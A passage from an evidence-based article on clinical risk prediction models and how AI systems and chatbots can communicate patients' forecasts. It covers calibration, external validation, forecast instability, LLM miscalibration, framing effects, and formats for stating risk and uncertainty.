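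The opposite failure is a model that gives every patient the average risk. It is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. *Do Publicly Available Risk Calculators Apply to Adult Spinal Deformity Surgery?* found that two surgical calculators similarly had strong calibration but poor discrimination for most complications. Such a tool may help a hospital compare its complication rate with the expected rate, but a patient can't use it to learn whether her own risk is above or below average. The study concludes that the calculators may suit benchmarking better than counselling.

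Plain accuracy is a worse guide than either measure when the outcome is rare. If 2 in 100 patients have a complication, a program that always forecasts "no complication" is 98% accurate.

### Tests on patients from elsewhere

Hospitals differ in their patients, measurement methods and treatments, so a model can be accurate where it was built and wrong elsewhere. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) shows a test of a breast cancer model on new patients. Among women with a forecast 20% risk of recurrence within five years, between about 25% and 45% had one. At a forecast of 80%, the range was 78% to 100%, which is consistent with the model being right. A check therefore has to cover forecasts close to the patient's own.

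In joint replacement, few developers have tested their models on patients from another site or a later period. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, examined 150 publications on models or systems whose performance could be tested elsewhere. Only 27 (18%) applied the finished model, unchanged, to patients at an independent site, and 12 of those 27 were about a single commercial planning program. Seven of the 150 clearly tested a model on patients from a later period. In a partly different set of 172 publications, 27 reported calibration and 5 had a way of flagging or refusing cases the model might not handle.

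The calibration count makes the field look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the 172 concern tasks such as recognising an implant on an X-ray, where there may be no probability to calibrate. One author also did all the selecting and classifying. A proper outside test supports a model's forecasts only for the outcomes it covered. One joint-replacement model in the review had an AUROC of 0.78 for death within 30 days and 0.61 for readmission in the same period, so a hospital could reasonably use its forecast of death and ignore its forecast of readmission.

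### One patient's forecast can change when the model is refitted

A model can perform well on average and still give very unstable forecasts for individuals. If the developers had recruited a different 500 patients from the same hospitals, they would have built a slightly different model. Its AUROC would probably be much the same, but its forecast for a particular person might be quite different.

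Bootstrapping shows this without any new patients. A computer draws 500 records at random from the original 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some patients appear several times and about a third not at all. It builds a new model from this sample, including the choice of which facts to use, and records the new forecast for the same person. It repeats this process, often thousands of times. The model is stable for her if the forecasts are close together, but if they vary widely, her original forecast depended a good deal on who happened to be in the dataset.

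Riley and colleagues tested how much a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack changed when they refitted the model. They built one model from 40,830 patients and another, by the same method, from 500 of them, and refitted each 10,000 times. The 500-patient model gave one person a risk of 24%, but 95% of that person's refitted forecasts fell between about 8% and 58%, a range that a doctor shown only the 24% would not have seen.

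Small shifts in estimated risk also matter when a patient is near the threshold for a decision. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The original model estimated his risk at 5.1%, but the refitted models averaged 4.7%, which would lead him to decline the biopsy.

Larger datasets reduce this sort of instability, but there are other sorts that bootstrapping does not normally measure. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) predicted whether ovarian tumours were cancerous in the same 100 patients. They varied the type of model, how the tumour was measured, how missing data were handled and which hospital supplied the training patients, which gave 594 reasonable ways of building the same tool. They then trained each version on 100 different samples, making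 59,400 models.

When only the sample of patients varied, the middle 95% of a patient's forecasts spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the span still averaged 39 points with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 99. Yet the average AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93. With a 10% risk as the threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models placed a given patient on the opposite side of that threshold from most models.

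The larger training sets were synthetic, and forecasts of rarer outcomes would differ by fewer percentage points. On the other hand, all the models used the same six facts about each patient, so their forecasts probably differed less than those of real competing tools would.

Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that hospitals should abandon such models. A rule based on a forecast can improve results across a whole population even if many individual forecasts are unreliable. That argument is persuasive for a hospital deciding whom to refer, but weaker for a patient considering optional surgery, because she is deciding about one knee and does not benefit when errors cancel out across other people.

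### The patient belongs to several groups

A forecast is the frequency of an outcome among people who share certain features with the patient. She shares different features with different people, so more than one forecast can be correct for her. In the earlier knee example, 80% of all patients and 90% of the fitter half improved with surgery. If the woman is fit, both figures are correct forecasts for her because she belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

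A narrower group is usually more relevant, but it contains fewer people. Fit women of 68 who sleep badly and care for a husband are more like this patient than knee patients in general are, but a database may include only six of them. Developers have to stop narrowing the group at some point, and their choice of inputs determines which group she is in.

When an input is missing, the forecast describes a different group of patients without anyone noticing. If the tool has no information about her fitness, it can give her only the 80%. One of the spinal calculators describes the operation by a single procedure code, which understates how complex deformity surgery is. Many tools fill gaps with an estimate, as Barreñada and colleagues did for a blood marker that was missing in 31% of their patients. This is often best when training a model, but a patient's forecast should use their own result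 if it is available.

The fifth question is whether the model predicts an outcome that matters to the patient. The knee model with the AUROC of 0.77 forecast a change in a questionnaire score, but the woman may want to know when she can drive again and whether she will sleep. A forecast of "any complication" has a similar weakness, because it can combine a minor infection and a stroke in one percentage.

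### What stands behind a chatbot's percentage

A chatbot can run a validated model on the patient's details and report the result. It can also write "about 80%" without using such a model, generating the number the same way it generates the words around it. That number may not be based on a count of similar patients. It may come from a published average, or it may only be the kind of number that usually appears in such a sentence, and the patient can't tell which from reading it.

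Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, show how misleading such forecasts can be. They gave two language models the records of 3,228 intensive-care patients, sampled ten answers for each on whether the patient would die in hospital, and took the share of "yes" answers as the forecast. The better model had an AUROC of 0.76, much like the knee model, but its forecasts were wrong by an average of 24 percentage points. For the other model the AUROC was 0.69 and the average error 58 points. (The measure sorts patients into groups with similar forecasts and compares each group's forecast with its death rate.)

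Reasoning before answering did not help. Jang and colleagues read the probabilities directly from inside one model and found that, after reasoning, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient, whichever outcome it had picked. The written reasoning tended to settle on one outcome and leave out the evidence for the other. Training a model to set out the case for both outcomes cut the calibration error by 83% relative to a competing method. Training can therefore improve calibration, but these systems were specially trained to forecast deaths and sepsis, and a patient should not assume that a general chatbot has had similar training. *CURA* (2026) notes that calibration has received little attention in most work on language models for clinical risk.

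For surgery, *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* (Bellini, Panizzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. Most of the comparable evidence concerned the ASA grade, anaesthetists' scale of how ill a patient is, from I (healthy) to V (unlikely to survive without the operation). Across four studies, chatbots agreed with clinicians 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to 99%. Agreement on ASA grades fell by about 8 points with each step up in severity.

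Agreeing with an anaesthetist about a grade is also much easier than forecasting what will happen. In one of the studies, GPT-4 Turbo's estimates of the length of hospital stay were off by an average of 4.5 days, about the same as a baseline that ignored the patient's details. That model is now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. Bellini and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and note that every study reported some benefit from AI, which suggests that less favourable results went unpublished.

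Connecting the chatbot to a statistical model solves only part of the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models were generally consistent when they put probabilities into words, but that the words did not match the numbers well, and that adding a statistical method upstream did not fix this. The patient should therefore see the statistical model's own figure beside the explanation, with the model's name and the details it used.

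### ArteraAI Prostate, an authorised test

An authorised test provides firmer information for answering the five questions. The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, the biopsy-image test described earlier, for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread. Doctors are meant to use it as an aid alongside other clinical facts. The authorisation covers forecasts of metastasis and death, but not of how much surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance would help.

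Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* (2025), a web page that reproduces the FDA's decision summary, gives the counts behind the percentages from the validation study, which covered three American sites:

| Risk category | Men | Metastases | Ten-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5) |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8) |
| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6) |

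The test clearly separates high-risk men from the rest. Its calibration is harder to judge, because men in the low and intermediate categories also get an individual percentage, but the study reports outcomes only by category. A rough comparison is possible using the company's reproducibility test, which repeatedly scanned samples from 52 men. Individual forecasts in that test ranged from 2.2% to 4.5% in the low category and from 4.7% to 9.9% in the intermediate one. The observed rates of 3.3% and 6.6% fall inside those ranges, which is reassuring but doesn't replace a calibration plot.

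Seven of the 52 samples also changed category at least once in 15 repeated scans. One was "low" nine times and "intermediate" six times, although its forecast stayed close to 4.5%. A man near a boundary would learn more from the percentage than from the category.

The test's data represent some men better than others. Most of the 10,009 men in the training data came from radiotherapy trials. Only 971 were on active surveillance, and 5 of those developed metastases. The validation study is more useful for judging the forecast for men on surveillance. It included 314 of them, and the 234 in the low category had an estimated risk of 2.4%. The 9.0% risk for African American men in the low category is based on only 36 men and two metastases, with an interval from 1.3% to 26.3%. An African American man on surveillance with a low result belongs to both groups, but neither figure is specific to men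 like him.

The forecast uses only the biopsy image. Laboratories can enter PSA and other clinical details, but these appear on the report without affecting the forecast, so the doctor has to weigh them separately. Metastasis and death matter to almost everyone, but a man choosing between surgery and surveillance also needs forecasts for continence and sexual function, which the test does not provide.

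Patients and doctors should also check which product they have. A brochure from the company, Artera, describes a commercial laboratory test with a similar name that is marketed as predicting the benefit of short-term hormone therapy. The FDA's authorisation does not cover that claim. The estimates in a sample report for that test are calibrated to 1,236 men who had radiotherapy between 1992 and 2009. *Optimizing clinical risk stratification of localized prostate cancer* reports that the company's earlier model, which combined images with clinical data, improved on standard risk categories by 0.02 to 0.14 in AUROC. An improvement of 0.02 would make little difference to most decisions.

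### What patients notice on an AI label

Patients cannot be expected to read a regulatory file, so some researchers propose short labels for medical AI, somewhat like food labels. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) tested what such a label should contain. In one experiment, 340 American patients chose repeatedly between two versions of an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and said which they would trust more.

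Mentioning regulatory approval raised the probability of trust by 19 percentage points. High rather than low accuracy raised it by 17, and oversight by a clinician by 16. Describing a test on outside patients rather than the developer's own raised it by only 2.8. The comparison is a little unfair, since every label mentioned some form of validation but only some mentioned approval. The app also detected a condition and made no forecast, and more than three-quarters of the participants had a degree. Still, a patient who trusts a tool because it is "approved" may not ask whether anyone tested it on people like her. A plainer line, such as "tested on 886 men at three US hospitals, 72 of them Black", might have more effect than the words "external validation", though the experiment didn't include one.

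### When to withhold the number

Sometimes the right output is no personal percentage at all. The checks above suggest withholding it in these cases:

- The system cannot name the model that produced the number, or nobody has tested that model on outside patients.
- The outside test found poor calibration in the range where this patient's forecast falls, and no one has corrected it since.
- The patient lies outside the population the developers studied, or too few similar people stand behind the forecast.
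- An important input is missing and a plausible value for it could change the decision.
- The model forecasts a different outcome from the one the patient asked about.

Some tools already withhold results in this way. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes a system for measuring leg alignment that gives no result for implants it does not support. For forecasts, Barreñada and colleagues suggest requiring the equivalent of at least ten similar patients. That minimum is low, because if 8 of 10 similar patients improved, the true chance of improvement could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

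An unstable forecast need not be withheld if it still settles the choice. By the crude sum used earlier, surgery is the better option when its chance of success exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{\text{present knee}+\text{cost of recovery}}{100}.$$

The threshold $p^*$ is 50% for the man who rated his knee at 40 and took off 10, and 85% for the woman with the dependent husband. If refitted models put the chance of success anywhere between 60% and 80%, he should still have the operation and she should still wait. Only a patient whose threshold falls within that range, such as the one at 70%, needs a better forecast, and the AI system should tell her that the model's forecast cannot settle her choice.

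Instead of a personal number, the system can give the result for a broader group and describe who was in it, or direct the patient to a clinician who can obtain the missing test. But a strict rule would withhold numbers most often from minorities and from patients with unusual combinations of illnesses because, as Riley and colleagues point out, forecasts are most uncertain for people who are poorly represented in the training data. Giving these patients a bad number would be no fairer, so developers should record who gets no forecast and recruit more of those patients for the next version.

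## Wording the chance of benefit and harm

Even a forecast that passes every check can lead to different choices depending on its wording. The best-known evidence comes from McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. The underlying statistics were the same for everyone, but some people read how many patients live and others read how many die:

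| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival wording | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive at one year, 34 at five years | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive at one year, 22 at five years |
| Mortality wording | 10 die during or soon after treatment, 32 by one year, 66 by five years | None die during treatment, 23 by one year, 78 by five years |

Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival wording preferred radiotherapy over surgery, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

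Either treatment is a reasonable choice, because surgery kills some patients immediately but leaves more alive after five years than the other treatment does. How the odds are worded shouldn't affect the choice, since "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" describe the same probability.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. A common version of the value function is

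$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & x<0\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 1 because losses weigh more. In later work on gambles, they estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.88 and $\lambda$ at 2.25. With those numbers, going from 90 survivors to 100 adds 5.1 units of value, while going from 10 deaths to none adds 17.1. Radiotherapy's early advantage therefore counts for over three times as much in the mortality wording. (The estimates come from choices about money, so only the direction should be taken seriously.) Another possible explanation is that people treat the wording as a hint. A surgeon who says that 90 in 100 patients live may sound as if they are recommending the operation.

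### How consistent the effect is

Making Numbers Meaningful is a series of systematic reviews of experiments that compared ways of giving health numbers to the public. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) drew on 161 articles for their review of single probabilities, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. They grade the evidence on each question as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient.

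In all 11 findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought success more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure. For bad outcomes, four findings showed that people thought the outcome more likely when they read the chance that it would happen than when they read the chance that it wouldn't, and four showed no effect. The reviewers also found strong evidence that framing affects which treatment people say they would choose.

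But they found only one result on what people actually did. The grades also reflect how consistently an effect appears, not how large it is. So a gap of 26 percentage points among people imagining they had lung cancer is a poor guide to how much wording would sway a woman who has had a bad knee for years. One experiment in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* suggests that experience matters. Positive wording made people more likely to choose surgery when they based their decision on the numbers they were given rather than on their own experience.

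### Survival, death or both

The usual advice is to give both the positive and the negative frame. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), quality criteria drawn up by a group of researchers, included this advice in their original 2005 checklist. But *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found that only 10 of 198 decision aids gave both frames for the same information. Another 66 used only negative wording, and 87 used positive wording for some facts and negative wording for others.

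Mixing positive and negative frames is most misleading when the frame changes between options. In the knee example, a truthful leaflet could include the figures that 80 in 100 people improve with surgery and 55 in 100 do not improve without it. A hurried reader would compare 80 with 55 and see a gain of 25, but the real gain is 35 because 45 in 100 improve without surgery.

When people see both positive and negative wording, their choices resemble those of people who see only the positive wording. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did people who saw survival rates alone. Those who saw only death rates were less inclined to choose it. The cancer review describes a similar result for a more toxic but more effective treatment, which people found less desirable under negative wording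 than under positive or mixed wording.

### Absolute and relative risk

An absolute risk is the chance itself, and a relative risk compares it with another chance. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, use the example of a risk that rises from 3% to 4.5%. That is a 50% relative increase, but it affects only 1.5 more people in every 100. A rise from 30% to 45% is also a 50% relative increase, and it affects 15 more people in every 100.

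Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that relative figures make an effect seem larger. They also found that relative figures change people's intentions more than absolute ones do. An earlier review, *Evidence based risk communication*, concluded that people understand absolute risk reductions more accurately, and that absolute figures seem less likely to persuade them to accept a treatment.

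An AI system should give absolute risks, because adding the baseline risk to a relative figure probably doesn't stop the figure from misleading people. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, physicians rated a treatment as more effective when they saw the relative reduction, even if the baseline was stated. In the British hip-replacement experiment, relative figures given beside an average also made some estimates worse.

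An AI system still has to choose between two absolute formats. People worry less about a side effect when they read "3 more in 100, on top of 10 in 100" than when they read "13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100". Although the first format makes the added risk clearer, the second is the safer default for comparing options because it gives the total risk for each one and still lets the patient see the difference.

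Doctors often use a third format, the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute difference. For the knee operation it is 1/0.35, or about 3 operations for each extra person who improves. This format is compact, but it makes risks harder for patients to understand. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial, whatever its number needed to treat.

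### "30 in 100", "30%" and "1 in X"

The choice between "30 in 100" and "30%" matters less. Ancker and colleagues found no difference in how large a chance seems in the two formats, and graded that evidence as strong. A more recent experiment, *From numerical to empathy*, found that people's estimates of small chances were about 14 points higher when they saw a percentage than when they saw "in 100", though the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 25 points.

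Stating a chance as a number of people "in 100" makes clear what the number counts. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a psychiatrist who warned patients on Prozac of a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. A "25% chance of pain" after knee surgery could likewise be taken to mean pain on one day in four. The wording "25 in 100 people have pain" is harder to misread.

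AI systems should avoid giving a chance as "1 in X". In 16 of 22 findings, this format made a chance seem larger or more worrying than the same chance in another format. It also makes options harder to compare, because a larger X means a smaller chance (1 in 12 is less likely than 1 in 8). *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues) found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as "in 100".

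"About 23 in 100" is a better way to present a forecast than "23.47%", even though software makes the longer figure easy to print. The extra digits suggest a precision that few models have. Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which more decimal places made a risk seem larger, and percentages with two or more decimal places seemed less trustworthy than those with one or none.

### Numbers and words

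People interpret words such as "rare" and "common" differently from the way experts intend. On the European Commission's standard scale for the side effects of medicines, "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Twelve findings in Ancker and colleagues' review compared words from this scale with the matching numbers, and overall the words made side effects seem more likely or more worrying. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reached the same conclusion from ten randomised trials. The wording can also affect decisions, since people are less willing to take a drug when a side effect is described as "rare" than when it is described as affecting 0.1% of users.

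Much of this evidence concerns one official scale and fairly small risks. With other words, it is harder to predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate the chance. In one study, words made low chances seem higher and high chances seem lower, so calling an 80% chance of improvement "likely" might make it seem lower than it is.

Leaving out numbers altogether can also raise people's fears. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women considered hormone treatment for breast cancer. They rated its risk at 7.3 on average when they saw no probabilities and at 6.4 when they saw them in a picture. The format did not significantly affect which treatment they chose. In the audit, 49 of the 198 decision aids used only words for at least one piece of information.

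Chatbots add to the problem because they can easily turn "3 in 100" into "uncommon" when simplifying a text. Koliou and colleagues say that a language model explaining a forecast should keep the probability and time period it was given. They describe a Korean study in which a language model edited consent forms for liver surgery. The model shortened the sentences and improved two readability scores, but reviewers rated the edited descriptions of risk lower than the originals. Hospitals that use such tools therefore need someone to check the descriptions of risk as well as the reading level.

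### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid, usually of 100 small figures, with coloured figures representing people who have the outcome. Ancker and colleagues conclude that a chance seems smaller when shown in a full array than when given as a number, and they again grade the evidence as strong. That grade seems generous, since about half of the findings showed no difference. The findings more consistently show that adding a full array to a number doesn't change the perceived chance.

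The design of a picture matters more than the decision to use one. An icon array that shows only the 3 people with a complication and leaves out the other 97 makes the risk seem larger. The shape of the icons makes no difference, and there is little reason to animate them, given the same research team's commentary, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

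Pictures can help people understand, and both *Evidence based risk communication* and the first part of Benda and colleagues' review support using them. But pictures are not always neutral. In one experiment on the outcomes of an operation, people were more willing to have it when the numbers came with visuals. A sensible default is to give the number with a full array beside it. The array also shows both frames at once, because the patient can count the coloured figures or the plain ones.

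### Time periods and denominators

In the lung cancer example, more patients are alive after one year with radiotherapy (77, against 68 with surgery), but more are alive after five years with surgery (34, against 22). Anyone who reported survival at only one of these times would largely have chosen the treatment for the patient. McNeil and colleagues also found that people were more attracted to surgery when they saw life expectancy, which adds up survival over the whole period, than when they saw the chance of being alive at particular times.

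The same problem arises with an unruptured brain aneurysm. Suppose, with made-up figures, that repair carries a 5% risk of a stroke now, and that an untreated aneurysm has a 1% risk of bursting each year. The chance that it bursts within $t$ years is

$$1-0.99^{t},$$

which is 1% after one year and 18% after 20. Over one year waiting looks much safer than repair, and over 20 years it looks much more dangerous. The two risks are equal after about five years. A woman of 45 and a woman of 85 with identical aneurysms would need different time periods, because the younger one has many more years in which it could burst.

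A system should use the same period for every option and start counting from the same day. If the better option changes over time, it should also give figures for a second period. Only 68 of the 198 decision aids stated a time frame.

Denominators should match too. In an experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 in 10,000 people than when they read that it killed about 24 in 100, though the second risk is almost twice as high. Later studies disagree about how often denominators mislead people in this way. But using the same denominator throughout has no downside, and *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence* reports that it makes comparison easier, as do round numbers. IPDAS guidance also recommends a set period, a clear denominator and consistent formats across options. The guidance doesn't settle every choice in this section.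 *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that the literature had grown so much by 2021 that the IPDAS reviewers covered only selected topics.

### A study in a Chinese hospital

Most of these experiments changed one feature of a message and asked people what they thought. Niu and Liu (2026), in *Optimizing physician-patient communication through an integrated perspective of prospect theory*, instead changed the whole conversation between doctor and patient before a real procedure. They studied 320 patients facing elective surgery or another planned invasive procedure at a two-campus hospital in Henan province. Doctors at one campus used a new communication method with 160 patients, and doctors at the other campus talked to the other 160 in the usual way.

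In the new method, doctors described the patient's own condition and the outcomes of similar patients. They presented the benefits, the risks and the consequences of no treatment together, and gave small risks as frequencies. They then proposed a plan, asked about the patient's questions and needs, responded or revised their explanation, and reached a decision with the patient.

| Outcome | New method | Usual conversation |
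|---|---|---|
| Understanding of risk (0–10) | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Trust in physicians (0–10) | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Accepted the proposed treatment | 92.5% | 78.8% |
| Complications within 30 days | 11.3% | 26.9% |

The study cannot show that the method caused these results. A random draw decided which campus used it, but with only one campus in each group, any other difference between them could explain the results. The campuses had different doctors and different mixes of patients. Surgery made up 62.5% of procedures at one campus and 45.6% at the other, and 1.9% and 10.6% of patients, respectively, paid for their own care. Niu and Liu adjusted for many such differences, but they lacked full records of the surgical teams and the quality of anaesthesia, either of which could affect complications.

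The scores for understanding and trust come from scales made for this study, without extensive independent validation. The gap in trust is about five standard deviations, so almost every patient at one campus trusted their doctors more than almost any patient at the other. Better communication alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. Higher acceptance isn't clearly better, because a well-informed patient may have sound reasons to refuse.

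Even if the method worked, the study could not show which part helped, because the doctors changed both the wording and the discussion. Better evidence on understanding comes from a 2024 review that Niu and Liu cite. It included nine randomised trials of aids for explaining the risks of surgery and similar procedures, and in seven of them patients understood or remembered the statistics better.

### Rewriting a misleading forecast

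Suppose a program tells the woman with the bad knee: "Your complication risk is 50% higher than average." The statement may be perfectly true, but it has several faults:

- It gives a relative risk with no baseline. If the average is 2 in 100, her risk is 3 in 100, but if the average is 20 in 100, her risk is 30 in 100. She may also think that she has a 50% chance of a complication.
- "Complication" could mean a sore wound or a stroke.
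- It has no time period.
- "Average" could refer to everyone who has the operation or only to women of her age.
- It mentions only harm, and only in negative terms.
- It leaves out what would happen without the operation, so she can't use it to compare her options.

A better version would give her the following table. The figures are illustrative, and the first row repeats the knee example used earlier.

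| Of 100 people like you | Knee replacement now | Exercise and painkillers, no operation this year |
|---|---|---|
| Knee clearly better one year from now | 80 yes, 20 no | 45 yes, 55 no |
| Serious complication within 90 days from now, such as a deep infection, blood clot or heart attack | 3 yes, 97 no | 1 yes, 99 no |

The right-hand column gives the baseline. Some people of 68 have a blood clot or a heart attack in any three months even without an operation, so the operation adds 2 complications per 100 people, not 3. The table no longer includes the average patient because she is choosing between having the operation and not having it. If she asks how she compares with other patients, the program can tell her that the figure for everyone having the operation is 2 in 100.

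The table also shows how much someone could slant the message while telling the truth. "Surgery triples your risk of a serious complication" is correct, and so is "surgery makes you 78% more likely to improve". In absolute terms, with surgery, 2 more people in 100 have a serious complication and 35 more have a clearly better knee. She still has to decide how bad a complication would be compared with another year of pain.

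The rewrite replaces one number with eight. Some patients will find that too many, so developers should test the table with patients before relying on it. An icon array for each cell could replace half of the numbers. It would also be safer for the program to fill in a fixed table from the risk model and have the chatbot explain it than to have the chatbot write a new comparison each time.

### Whether any wording is neutral

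A sceptic could say that these changes only replace one influence with another. Even the new table lists benefit before harm, and in one experiment people worried more about side effects when they read about the benefits first. Someone also has to decide which outcomes to include in the table.

The objection is largely right. Tversky and Kahneman point out that framing effects would disappear if people translated every description into one standard form, but people don't do this on their own. A developer could do it for them, but would have to choose the form, and the choice could change what people decide. In the lung cancer experiment, 82% of people chose surgery when they saw survival rates, and 56% did when they saw mortality rates. No group learned the facts without any wording, so nobody can say which figure is closer to what people really wanted.

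Giving both the chance of survival and the chance of death reduces the framing problem, because surgeons, hospitals and software companies can no longer present only the more flattering figure, and patients with the same forecast get the same information. Evidence suggests that people who see both figures choose much like those who see only the chance of survival. This does not prove that the combination is biased, since they may have found the survival figure more useful.

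The patient can also use both frames to test her decision. The program can tell her that 80 in 100 people improve, ask which way she is leaning, then point out that 20 in 100 do not and ask again. If her answer stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the wording. If it changes, the two options may be close to equal for her, or she may not yet know what she wants, and she should talk it over before booking an operation. The program needs a similar check, because the wording of a question can also sway a chatbot's advice.

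## Saying how uncertain the forecast is

Suppose a risk model forecasts that 70 in 100 people like the woman with the bad knee will have a clearly better knee a year after surgery, and that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 50 to 85. A decision aid could put this to her as follows:

> Of 100 people like you, about 70 have a clearly better knee one year after surgery and 30 do not. Nobody can tell in advance which group you will be in. The 70 is an estimate, and the true number is probably between 50 and 85. The range is wide because the model learned from few people with your combination of illnesses.

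The second sentence is about chance uncertainty, and the last three are about model uncertainty. Separating the two helps because she can sometimes reduce model uncertainty, for instance by having a test whose result the model didn't have.

A phrase such as "the AI is 70% sure" confuses the patient's chance of improving with the strength of the evidence for that estimate. A forecast that 95 in 100 patients will improve might be based on only 20 patients, 19 of whom improved. It sounds more certain than a forecast of 50 in 100 based on thousands of similar patients, but it rests on much less evidence.

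A plain sentence about chance is probably enough, since *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found no sign that icon arrays with randomly moving figures help.

Model uncertainty is harder to express. These are the main formats:

| Format | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | "Between 50 and 85 in 100" | Does not explain why the range is wide |
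| Verbal caution | "Your own chance may be higher or lower" | Applies to every forecast and gives no idea of how much |
| Statement of evidence quality | "The evidence for people over 80 is weak" | Does not show how far off the number might be |
| Shaded icon array | 50 dark figures, 35 grey, 15 pale | The grey figures can look like a third kind of patient |

### Drawing a range

Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) found in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* that shading did no better than other ways of drawing a range. They showed 1,300 UK adults a genetic report for a fictional woman with a *BRCA1* variant, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The report gave her risks as ranges, such as "2 to 5 out of 8 women" for ovarian cancer. One group read only text. The others also saw rows of eight icons, in which the uncertain icons were grey, faded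 gradually from black to grey, or were black with arrows above them marking the ends of the range.

The main outcome was whether people understood the basic messages, such as that Carla's risk of breast cancer was higher than other women's. Their scores did not differ significantly between the four formats. People who saw any of the arrays remembered the numbers somewhat better than people who read only text, averaging 3.75 out of 8 against 3.15. The arrows made the breast cancer risk seem slightly higher than text alone did, perhaps because the uncertain figures beneath them were solid black. While the researchers were designing the arrays, one person thought the grey figures represented women who had not had treatment.

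No group saw a single number without a range, so the experiment can't show whether ranges help or confuse people. Anyone who put Carla's risk of ovarian cancer at "3 out of 8" was also marked correct, even if they had forgotten there was a range. The experiment therefore mostly tested how well people understood the size of the risk, rather than its uncertainty. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more people understood the imprecision from a description in words than from an array with a gradient. A decision aid should probably write the range out and treat shading as optional.

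### Cautions that change very little

Many online tools rely on a sentence of caution. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024) tested two such sentences in a pilot and two experiments with a total of 4,724 people. In the first experiment, 1,777 UK adults imagined that they had kidney cancer and chose between monitoring and an operation to remove part of the kidney. They then looked at a realistic forecasting tool and chose again. A third of them saw no caution, a third read that the true benefit to them might be higher or lower, and the rest read that the tool's estimates were "less well tested" for people like them.

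Neither caution had a detectable effect on trust in the tool, worry, confidence in the decision, or whether people changed their choice. In the second experiment, with 2,068 people from various countries, the average trust score was only very slightly lower with the warning about testing (4.95) than without it (5.08).

The warning barely reduced trust in the tool, even though it came after the word "ATTENTION:" in bold. That may be some comfort to developers who fear that candour will lose them their users' trust, but people ought to put less trust in a tool that nobody has properly tested on people like them. Participants saw the page only once and had no real decision to make, so some may have skimmed it. Their general trust in doctors, scientists and medical institutions did predict their trust in the tool. Among those who had first chosen monitoring, the more trusting were also more likely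 to switch to surgery after seeing the tool.

Describing the quality of the evidence did little better in a German trial by Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*. The 1,633 people in the analysis each read one of eight summaries of research on an invented drug for tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. Of those who read that "studies show" the drug can help, 15% thought its benefit was proven, compared with 11% of those who read that "studies indicate" it may help, a difference that could be due to chance.

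The most cautious version listed three problems: the studies were small, the people in them had worked in noisy places, and the manufacturer had not published all its results. Of its readers, 47% thought the drug possibly helpful, compared with 56% of those who read about two problems and 52% of those who read about one. Belief in the drug did not fall steadily as more problems were listed. The average intention to take it was between 3.20 and 3.34 on a five-point scale in all eight groups.

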